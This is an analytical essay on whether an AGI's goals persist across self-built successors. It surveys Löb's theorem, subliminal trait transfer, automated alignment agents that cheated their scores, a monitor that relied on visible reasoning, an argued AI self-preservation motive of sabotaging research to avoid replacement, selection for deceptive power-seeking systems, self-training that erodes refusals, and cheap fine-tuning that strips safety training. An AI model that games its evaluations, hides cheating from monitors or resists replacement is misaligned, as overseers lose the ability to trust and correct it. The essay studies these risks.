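In words, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. P could be "releasing this virus is safe". An AGI that can prove in T that T is always right about safety can therefore also prove that releasing the virus, or any other action, is safe, so its proofs of safety are worthless.

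The theorem seems less strange once you see why it holds. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If T proves S, it also proves the equivalent sentence "if T proves S, then P".
2. A proof can be checked mechanically, and T is strong enough to express the check. So if T proves S, it also proves "T proves S". Combined with step 1, this gives a proof of P.
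3. Steps 1 and 2 are simple enough to carry out inside T. So T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Together with step 3, this gives "if T proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S.
5. So T proves S after all, and by steps 1 and 2 it proves P.

Nothing in the argument depends on whether P is true.

The AGI can avoid the trap if its successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An AGI that reasons in T₁₀₀ can safely approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. The hundredth successor reasons in T₀ and can't approve a successor of its own. Each generation therefore has to be able to prove a little less than the one before, even though it is supposed to be more capable, and the number of generations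 is limited from the start.

Another option is to let the agents trust their successors without deriving that trust from a sound theory. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such agents tend to be consistent but unreliable, because of the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an AGI has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it concludes that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, and so on, so the button never gets pressed.

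The successor could instead hand each proof to its parent, which checks it before allowing the action. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a parent that has checked a proof doesn't need to trust the successor's reasoning in general. But the parent has to supervise every important decision, and the successor can act only as fast as the parent can check. Researchers have also obtained positive results for agents that accept any outcome above a fixed threshold. When Demski and Garrabrant wrote, nobody had extended these results to more useful ways of making decisions.

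The obstacle matters much less for systems that don't act on proofs. People trust their doctors without proof, and today's language models prove nothing before they answer. An AGI that was content to be 99.9 per cent sure of its successor could rely on tests, experience and an understanding of the successor's design. Löb's theorem also shows only that an AGI can't prove its successor faithful in this particular way, so the successor could still be faithful. The obstacle therefore does little to weaken the idea that goals will usually pass on. It is more of a problem for the claim that failure is vanishingly unlikely, since proof would have been the obvious way to get from 99.9 per cent to near certainty.

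### Would an AGI refuse to build a successor it couldn't align?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, draws a hopeful conclusion from these difficulties. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that built it for the same reasons that it threatens people. In his view, an AI that understands this and hasn't solved the alignment problem will decline to improve itself.

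The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar result with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In the model, an AI that makes paperclips can switch on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. The second AI might take all the resources, including those of the first, so the paperclip maker faces the same control problem as the people who built it and leaves the second AI off. Salib thinks the model depends on two debatable assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only by creating such specialised systems, and that it can't solve alignment.

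Salib argues that an AI may not care about its *objective function*, the formula that scored its behaviour in training. If it doesn't, copying that function's code into a successor might not pass on the AI's goals, even though having code to copy seems like a big advantage over people, whose values are vague. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which required a key. The objective rewarded it only for opening chests, but chests were always more plentiful than keys during training, so collecting every key worked well. When the researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which training produces a goal that coincided with reward in the training environment but isn't the one the designers rewarded.

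Salib gives the example of an AI that developers rewarded for making paperclips and that came to value bending metal. It uses the same objective to train a successor, which discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is better at the objective, but the parent wanted bent metal and now has a stronger rival for the metal. To pass on its real goal, the parent would have to find that goal among its billions of weights, which is much the same problem that human researchers face. Even exact copies may be rivals, because if the parent's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, each copy will want the metal for itself.

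If Salib is right about this, premise 3 has a serious problem. A benign AGI that trained its successor exactly as people had trained it might still get a system with different motives. But his conclusion also makes the problem less serious, because a benign AGI that knows it can't pass on its motives won't build a successor, and its lineage will end with a benign machine.

Whether an AI chooses not to improve itself depends on which abilities it gains first. Salib expects it to recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and only later become able to align the result. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, but very few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if they can influence it. That would give people a chance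 to solve alignment before AIs do.

There are several good objections. An AI could improve itself in ways that pose little risk to its goals, for example by running on faster chips, gathering better information or building narrow tools. It could also run short-lived copies of itself and delete each one when it finishes its task. Salib concedes that faster hardware is fairly safe, though he thinks a mind running many times faster might develop new priorities. But an AI could start with the safer improvements, and a series of modest ones might make it capable enough to solve alignment. By then it could be far more capable than people.

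The danger of building a successor with different goals may also deter the wrong AGIs. An AGI with a simple goal may find it easier to check that a successor shares it, while one that cares about everything people care about has more to get wrong. An AGI that doesn't mind what its successor values has no reason to wait. If Salib's incentive works only on careful AGIs, the others will get ahead.

An AGI that expects to lose its position anyway has less reason to be careful. Suppose the AGI that expects to save 10,000 lives could build a successor that would save 12,000 if it shared the goal and 200 otherwise. If the chance of success is only 30 per cent, building it saves 0.3 × 12,000 + 0.7 × 200 = 3,740 lives on average, so the AGI declines. But if its developers are about to replace it with an unrelated system that will save 200, building the successor becomes the better choice. Salib notes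 that developers are likely to stop running old models when they have better ones. He suggests that the AIs might respond by sabotaging human research, but an AGI that did that would itself be behaving badly.

The opposite view has well-known supporters. Omohundro argued that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument and adds that people might not like the changes an AI wants to make to itself.

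Present models show little sign of the reluctance Salib predicts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes frontier models as already helping to develop their successors. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) asked a commercial AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements it tried many. This isn't a direct test of Salib's prediction, because the new model was much weaker than the AI that built it and posed no threat to it. Today's models may also lack stable, self-regarding goals to protect. If so, that is a problem for Salib's argument, because a system could be able to build its successor before it has any goal that would make it hesitate.

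Caution will only stop an AGI from building a misaligned successor if the AGI knows that it can't align one. If it wrongly thinks it has solved the problem, it will go ahead and build the successor.

### Traits that pass on unnoticed

When one language model learns from another's output, it can pick up traits that nobody intended to pass on. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can happen even when the output is unrelated to those traits, and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigated how it works.

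In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that isn't purely numbers in the right format and fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats. Yet when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it names the cat more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

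A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could produce this. Suppose teacher and student both begin with weights θ, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change δ, so that its weights are θ + δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the weights changes the outputs on some set of prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

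δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so a small enough step moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the prompts are about. If the student started from different weights from the teacher, its own matrix would replace one of the Js, and the result could be positive or negative.

The calculation concerns the weights as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait. It also assumes that the teacher's trait is in its weights, whereas in the cat experiment the trait comes from an instruction. But the calculation is the same for good and bad traits, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misalignment passed from teacher to student in this way.

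Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Most experiments on open-weight models use *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how complicated the change can be. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher had a preference for wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it did so in 1 per cent at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The best rank varied from animal to animal, a preference for dolphins never transferred, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

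The wording of the system prompt mattered just as much. The student mentioned wolves up to 98 per cent of the time when the prompt in both training and testing described it as ChatGPT, but hardly ever when the test prompt described it as Qwen instead. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to how the model processed the name in the prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

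*Subliminal Steering* reports a more robust form of this transfer. The researchers gave the teacher its bias by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations as it worked, rather than by instructing it, and the bias reached the student even when they trained all of the student's weights. Nief and colleagues' explanation therefore can't cover every case, and it is still unclear how much of this would happen in ordinary development.

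The finding gives reasons both for and against premise 3. Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a benign character might be passed on without anyone having to define it. But the older model can't choose which traits it passes on, and a hidden flaw could be passed on with the good ones even if a filter removed every visible trace of it from the data. Transfer is also probably weakest to a much more capable successor, the case that matters most for premise 3, because such a successor is likely to be a new network that doesn't share the older model's starting weights.

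### AI systems as alignment researchers

An AGI could do alignment research and train its successor accordingly, rather than rely on accidental inheritance. The central difficulty is that a weaker system must train a stronger one. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced an early experiment on this problem, called *weak-to-strong generalization*. They trained a strong model (the student) on the answers of a weaker one (the teacher), mistakes included, to see whether the student would merely copy its teacher or do better. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60, a strong model trained on correct answers scores 90, and the student scores 80, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap.

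By 2026, AI agents were doing research on this problem. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that the agents succeeded in directions where it had expected them to fail, but also cheated in ways it hadn't anticipated. It concluded that automated research is already practical where a score can show whether an idea worked, and that the main bottleneck is now designing good scores.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied such agents to ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could build on one another's work, but they couldn't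 train the model on their own answers or on those of any stronger model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability.

The score is the share of the distance to perfection that a method covers. Raising a model from 60 to 90 per cent on a test closes 75 per cent of its gap. Each failure had three to five tests, which Chen and colleagues combined with a geometric mean so that a method had to do well on all of them. Closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of only 43. These are the best results:

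| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal rather than doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
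| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

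For all ten failures, the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had worked on.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best methods did better than the human proposals. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 per cent. But the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in a typical run. Starting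 the agents off with a human idea didn't help.

Most of this work doesn't directly test premise 3, because a powerful model was correcting much weaker ones. But in one part of the study, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 methods. The best needed only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is the closest existing test of whether an AI can align a more capable successor, and the result is encouraging. However, people chose the ten failures and supplied the tests. Sonnet 5 also wasn't trying to pass on its own goals, and it was only modestly weaker than the model it worked on.

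Anthropic lists further limits. Some failures may be so rare or so new that no test for them exists. The accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a successor would go through. Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that safety techniques could create a false sense of security if they work on current systems but fail on more powerful ones. Testing on a model 4.7 times as large is a useful check for this problem, but the gap between an AGI and a far more capable successor would be much larger.

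A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 of the agents' records, or 2.4 per cent. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

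*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why errors might slip through when no reliable score exists. Training pushes agents towards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers are bad at spotting. These mistakes may not look like human ones, and humans may be unable to assess some of the arguments. Agents that share weights and training data can also fail for the same reason, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Anthropic's study provides a hint of this, since 98 per cent of the proposed methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. So a benign AGI could be sincere, check its work with a thousand copies of itself and still approve a successor with the wrong motives.

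Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. Building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people do before handing over the rest, and that researcher would either be aligned with them or not. He would welcome help from AI, but he regards relying on it alone as a desperate gamble, since leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the last two years that he isn't sure anyone clearly foresaw. Passing the problem to the first AGIs would therefore make premise 1 even more important, because they would need both good motives and good judgement about when they had failed to pass those motives on.

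## Do errors in the goals build up over many generations?

Premise 3 covers a whole lineage, so an AGI that aligns its successor has completed only one step of it. Suppose each handover has a 1 per cent chance of losing the original goals, whatever happened before. The goals then survive *n* handovers with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for 10 handovers and 37 per cent for 100. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the risk at each handover has to be about 1 in 10,000 for 100 handovers, or 1 in 100,000 for 1,000. Nobody knows how many handovers there would be, but a lineage that replaced its systems every month would reach 100 in just over eight years.

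Goals could also shift slightly at each handover. If the shifts are equally large and go in unrelated directions, they partly cancel out, so after 100 handovers the goals will typically be about 10 times as far from the original as after one, compared with 100 times as far if the shifts all go the same way. Over many handovers, small shifts in a consistent direction can therefore change the goals more than larger random ones.

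The outlook is better if later generations can repair earlier mistakes. Suppose a generation with the right goals has a 1 per cent chance of producing one that is off course, and a generation that is off course has a 50 per cent chance of producing one that is back on course. Let *x* be the long-run share of generations that are off course. The flows in the two directions have to balance:

0.01 × (1 − *x*) = 0.5 × *x*.

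This gives *x* = 0.01/0.51, or about 2 per cent, however long the lineage lasts.

That figure is reassuring only if a generation with the wrong goals does no lasting damage. The chance that at least one of 100 handovers goes wrong is still 63 per cent, and a single hostile AGI might be enough to cause such damage.

Some errors also prevent their own repair. An AGI may acquire a wrong goal and then protect it, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would, or an error may damage the test that should have caught it. If 1 in 100 errors is of this kind, the chance of permanent loss is 1 in 10,000 per generation. Repair doesn't reduce this risk, so it builds up to about 1 per cent after 100 generations and about 63 per cent after 10,000.

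An error can block its own repair even if no machine wants to protect it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrite their own programs and keep an archive of earlier versions. New tests may expose a flaw in the current program, but that program can still outrank a correct repair in the archive because of its scores on the old tests. The process for choosing successors can also change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a revised process may accept changes the old one would have rejected, so developers have to recheck any earlier guarantee.

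### Could goals last for millions of years?

The most detailed case that goals can last is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They discuss what someone could build with enough investment in stability, but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

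The argument starts with how goals are stored. Writing preserves only a small part of what people think, so we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind and ask it how the original goals apply to a new case. If it kept copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

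Digital error correction would keep copies of the goals accurate. Suppose each stored copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks. If a computer keeps three copies and resets them all to the majority value at each check, an error gets through only when at least two flip, which happens in about 3 in a million checks. With five copies, an error gets through in about 1 in 100 million checks.

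A computer can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each part several times on different hardware and passing on the most common result. To keep the overall error rate constant in a calculation of *w* steps, the number of repetitions has to grow in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows in proportion to *w* log *w*. Raising *w* from 10¹² to 10²⁴ makes the calculation a trillion times longer but only doubles the number of repetitions.

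This part of the case is convincing if the errors are independent. That is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, and keeping copies far apart protects against most larger accidents. Accidental corruption of a stored goal is therefore an extremely unlikely way for a lineage to go wrong.

But Forethought acknowledges that error correction doesn't protect against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AGI has to keep learning to act competently. If its goals are spread through the same network as its knowledge, learning may change them even if the hardware makes no errors. The concepts used to express the goals may also change meaning, as in an ontological crisis.

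Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to contain this kind of drift:

- For an important decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AGI and tells it only what it needs to know to judge the case. This copy has had no earlier opportunity to drift.
- Several fresh copies receive the evidence and arguments in different orders. If their verdicts depend on the order, the institution knows that something is wrong.
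- Systems that do routine work go back to a tested state at frequent intervals. Those that need long experience work under supervisors that have changed less.
- Many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on what to do, which removes drift that is effectively random.

A vote doesn't help if the same information misleads every voter, another common-cause failure. Supervisors also have to distinguish drift from a justified change of mind. The report suggests giving a less-informed copy a short but accurate summary of what the more experienced one now wants. If the less-informed copy is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced one has probably drifted. But a copy that shares its makers' moral blind spots might also reject a real improvement. As a last resort, the institution could avoid troublesome arguments, or even halt philosophy and technological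 progress.

These methods depend on two large conditions, that the institution can already build aligned AGI and that it has uncontested military and economic dominance. The report gives reasons to think people could eventually solve the necessary alignment problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could prevent anyone else from using unaligned AI. Even so, the argument assumes premise 1 and much of premise 4.

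It also fits premise 3 less well than it first appears to. Testing works best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, and an institution can guarantee that by never improving its AI. The argument for stability is therefore strongest for a lineage that has stopped developing, but premise 3 is about successors that become more capable. For an institution that wants such successors, the report suggests taking small steps and having many testers check each decision of a slightly stronger system. It offers this as a hope, without evidence that the method would work over a long series of steps.

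Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find the arguments about preserving information and resisting outside threats solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it is only more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

### Would a correctable lineage correct itself?

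The first AGIs may not need exactly the right goals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a sufficiently corrigible AGI will tend to become more corrigible over time. Most agents prefer successors that share their own goals, so they pass on any mistake in those goals. A corrigible AGI instead prefers successors that share its overseers' preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseers would want its approximation to improve. Christiano described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that AGIs can start from many different points and still move towards it.

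If the first generation's error is at most *e*, and each later generation halves the error it inherits but adds a new error of at most *e*, the total always stays below 2*e*, because *e* + *e*/2 + *e*/4 + … never exceeds 2*e* and falls short of it after any finite number of generations. If each generation instead enlarges the inherited error by 10 per cent, the first error alone will be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 generations. Christiano in effect argues that a corrigible AGI multiplies inherited errors by a factor below 1. He gives a reason to expect this but doesn't prove or measure it.

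Yudkowsky doubts that such a basin would form naturally, because he expects strong planning ability to work against corrigibility. Christiano answers that an AGI whose aim is to do what its overseers want has no separate goal that their corrections could frustrate. This answer works if training gives the AGI that aim, but Yudkowsky's objection still stands if training only teaches the AGI to behave as though it had the aim.

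Even a sincerely helpful AGI could misunderstand what its overseers want. If it thinks any method of winning their approval is legitimate, each generation may get better at winning approval and treat this as progress.

Christiano has a good argument about the direction an AGI inside the basin would move. He does not show that current training methods put a system inside it, or that the system would stay there through large increases in ability. If he is right about the basin, premise 3 requires much less precision than the first calculation suggested, but the designers still have to know where the basin's edges are.

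### Selection for systems that spread

A lineage's goals may also drift in a consistent direction that nobody chose. Dan Hendrycks (2023), the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems could evolve. Natural selection can act on anything, living or not, whose traits vary, carry over to later generations and affect how widely it spreads. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will tend to adopt and copy the systems that give them an advantage. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and look after their own interests. Simon, by contrast, expected selection to eliminate unsafe machines.

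A rare trait can become common even if it gives only a small advantage. Suppose one system in a million has a trait that gives it 5 per cent more copies per generation than the others. After about 283 generations, systems with this trait will be as common as those without it. But if an institution finds and removes 10 per cent of them in each generation, their relative numbers change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 each generation, and they die out. Removing any share above about 4.8 per cent would reverse the trend.

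This is close to Forethought's reply to the selection argument. Evolution depends on errors in copying DNA, but digital error correction leaves almost no errors when software is copied. Systems would still differ because they have different experiences, but frequent resets would limit those differences and testing would reveal many of the rest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect a dominant institution to prevent competitors from becoming powerful.

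The reply is good for the world it describes, but the institution can only remove harmful variants it recognises. If a harmful trait also helps a system pass tests, the institution will not remove it, and the testing will favour it. The reply is much weaker in a world of competing developers, because a developer who removes a profitable trait may lose ground to one who keeps it. How much selection threatens premise 3 therefore depends heavily on premise 4.

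Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, and the philosopher Forrest Landry think that no institution could hold back selection indefinitely. They call their argument *substrate-needs convergence*. An AGI that maintains itself consists of machinery (its substrate) that needs certain materials, temperatures and sources of energy. Some of its parts and code will happen to affect the world in ways that help them persist or multiply, and these will become more common over time. The machinery will then gradually change its surroundings to suit its needs, which differ from those of the human body. They add that any control system can model only some of the effects its parts have on the world. They conclude that it will eventually fail to stop the process and that the resulting environment will kill people.

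The first part of this argument has the same logic as Hendrycks's, and it is plausible that conditions good for machines would often be bad for people, since a factory, for example, doesn't need breathable air. But incomplete control doesn't necessarily fail. In the example above, the institution missed 90 per cent of the harmful variants in each generation and still eliminated them. A change in the air or climate that threatened everyone would also be easier to detect than the many small causes behind it. Ellen and Landry identify a pressure that could last as long as the machines do, but they only assert that it will overcome every defence.

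Present language models are far from such machinery. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues much as Zador and LeCun did that the drive to survive comes from natural selection among things that have to maintain themselves, and that language models lack this drive. His argument is a good reason not to assume that today's models care about surviving. It is less reassuring about a lineage of AGIs that build and maintain their own hardware over many generations, because they would have begun to meet the conditions he considers important.

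Malevolence is not the most likely result under either selection argument, because selection favours traits that help a machine spread, and wanting to hurt people will seldom do that. Selection could favour hostility in a war or a contest for resources. Otherwise, it is more likely to weaken concern for people where that concern hinders spreading, leaving machines indifferent to them.

### Experiments on agents that change themselves

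Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI systems still behave safely after repeatedly retraining or modifying themselves. They have to measure safety separately from performance because, as *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes, better performance doesn't show that a system is still safe.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve by retraining their weights, storing memories, writing tools or reorganising the steps they use to complete a task. In one experiment, models set themselves programming problems and trained on their own attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, they gradually gave fewer safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers found that this kind of self-training could reduce safety even when the data contained nothing openly harmful.

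An agent with a memory changed much more suddenly. It handled simulated customer-service requests for 100 rounds and behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. In the ten rounds before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The researchers tested it with only ten questions every ten rounds, so the timing is approximate. But an average rate of drift could be misleading, since the long stable period didn't predict the collapse.

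Shao and colleagues also tried simple repairs, such as telling an agent to treat its memories only as references. These are some of the results:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, over three rounds | Requests for harmful code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds | Requests for harmful code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
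| Memories written by the researchers | Unsafe decisions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

None of the repairs restored the original level of safety. The workflow result is also a small example of selection. The search for a better workflow had rewarded success at programming without accounting for harm. The improved workflow generated three answers and selected one, and in one case it selected working malicious code over a harmless simulation because the malicious version was more detailed.

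Drift doesn't always go in the wrong direction. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) left their agents' weights unchanged and gave them a growing record of earlier decisions and rewards. Eight agents played a game in which collusion succeeded only if enough of them took part. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if the collusion succeeded and shrank by 20 per cent if it failed. The other agents' capital stayed the same.

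When success required four colluders, 76.8 per cent of the original agents colluded. Training them not to collude reduced this to 57.1 per cent with one method and 35.7 per cent with another. Over three rounds, collusion spread when it needed only two or four participants but declined, often almost to nothing, when it needed six or eight. The agents moved towards whichever behaviour earned them more. In a separate bargaining game, trained agents kept to their assigned roles for six rounds, while untrained ones increasingly abandoned them. Collusion in a game with invented capital is a weak test of morality, but the experiment suggests that designers who control the rewards can make good behaviour reinforce itself.

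The sharpest decline so far comes from a method called *self-distillation*. A model acts as the teacher when it receives an extra piece of text and as the student when it doesn't. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and the updated student becomes the next teacher. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, applied this method to 20 harmful requests that their models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was just the word "Excellent" or the sentence "I like Owls".

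With "Excellent", compliance with 440 other harmful requests rose from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 14B and from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 14B. Compliance didn't rise when the extra text was an instruction not to help, but it rose to as much as 64 per cent when the text came from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals. Harmless training requests chosen at random had no such effect, but the researchers found particular harmless requests that did.

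Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round amplifies the change. Drift grows fastest under this kind of steady pressure in one direction. Their largest model, with 32 billion weights, deteriorated most. However, they reported results from the training stage at which compliance was highest, leaving out models that had begun to produce nonsense, so the figures describe close to the worst point in each run. A model that helps with any request has also not acquired hostile aims, and is dangerous mainly because people can misuse it.

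Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much more general claim. They argue that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from outside correction and stay as safe as it was. Let V stand for human standards of safe behaviour and Mₜ for the system at generation *t*. The *mutual information* I(V; Mₜ) measures how much the system reveals about those standards. If each generation learns only from the one before, a basic theorem of information theory gives

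I(V; Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(V; Mₜ).

An isolated lineage can therefore never regain information about human values that it has lost. But the theorem doesn't show that it has to lose any, because the two sides can be equal, as they are when the lineage copies itself exactly.

They use a sampling argument to show that losses will occur. Suppose a system gives a certain safe response in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, and the next generation trains on 10,000 of those outputs. There is a 37 per cent chance that the training data contains no example of that response. They then assume that when the data contains neither a response nor anything similar, the response becomes less likely, by at least a roughly fixed proportion on average. The assumption is plausible for a network that keeps retraining on its own output, but their word "impossible" is stronger than the mathematics supports.

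Their experiments offer modest support for this. They ran two self-improving systems built on Qwen3-8B, a small model, for 20 rounds. In the system that retrained its weights, the average harmfulness of answers to jailbreak attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the system was already far from safe at the start. Both systems also became less truthful. The team added examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined in and wrote doctrine for it. These examples are individual cases with no comparison group, so they can't show how fast safety declines or whether the decline is inevitable.

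The argument assumes that each generation learns only from the current system's output, so it doesn't contradict *AGI and Lock-in*. An institution that kept the original AGI in storage and regularly consulted it would break that assumption. Wang, Li and their team propose outside checks on the training data and a return to an earlier version whenever the system has moved too far, but they tested neither. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes using several signs of drift to monitor quality and alignment together while a system improves itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* leaves open whether alignment can persist when systems revise and reuse their own methods of improvement over longer sequences of updates.

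## Would all later AGIs descend from the first ones?

Even a lineage that kept its goals for a million years would not protect anyone from an AGI outside it. Premise 4 is that no separate lineage with other motives will arise. The design of the first AGIs could bring this about in three ways. All later AGIs might descend from the first ones and inherit their motives. Other developers might imitate the first successful design, including its motives. Or the first AGIs, or the people who own them, might prevent anyone else from building one.

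### Descent and imitation

Descent can keep later AGIs benign only if everyone who wants an AGI has to start from one of the first AGIs or get one to build it. This may well happen in a loose sense, since developers already use AI systems to write much of their code. But an AGI that helps build a new system doesn't necessarily choose its goals. An engineer could ask a benign AGI to fix one piece of training software at a time, then train the new system towards any goal he liked. To prevent this, the first AGIs would have to recognise such projects and refuse to help, and it would have to be impossible to build an AGI without their help.

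Imitation requires less of the first AGIs, since companies copy successful products anyway. But it spreads benign motives only if those motives are hard to separate from the abilities that competitors want. Loosemore said the mechanisms that made his design safe would also make it very powerful. If he is right, a rival who left them out would build a weaker machine.

Safety and ability are easier to separate in language models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than 200 dollars retraining models that Meta had taught to refuse harmful requests. The largest refused only about 1 per cent of such requests in two tests and kept its general abilities. These models are old, and losing their refusals left them open to misuse but did not make them hostile.

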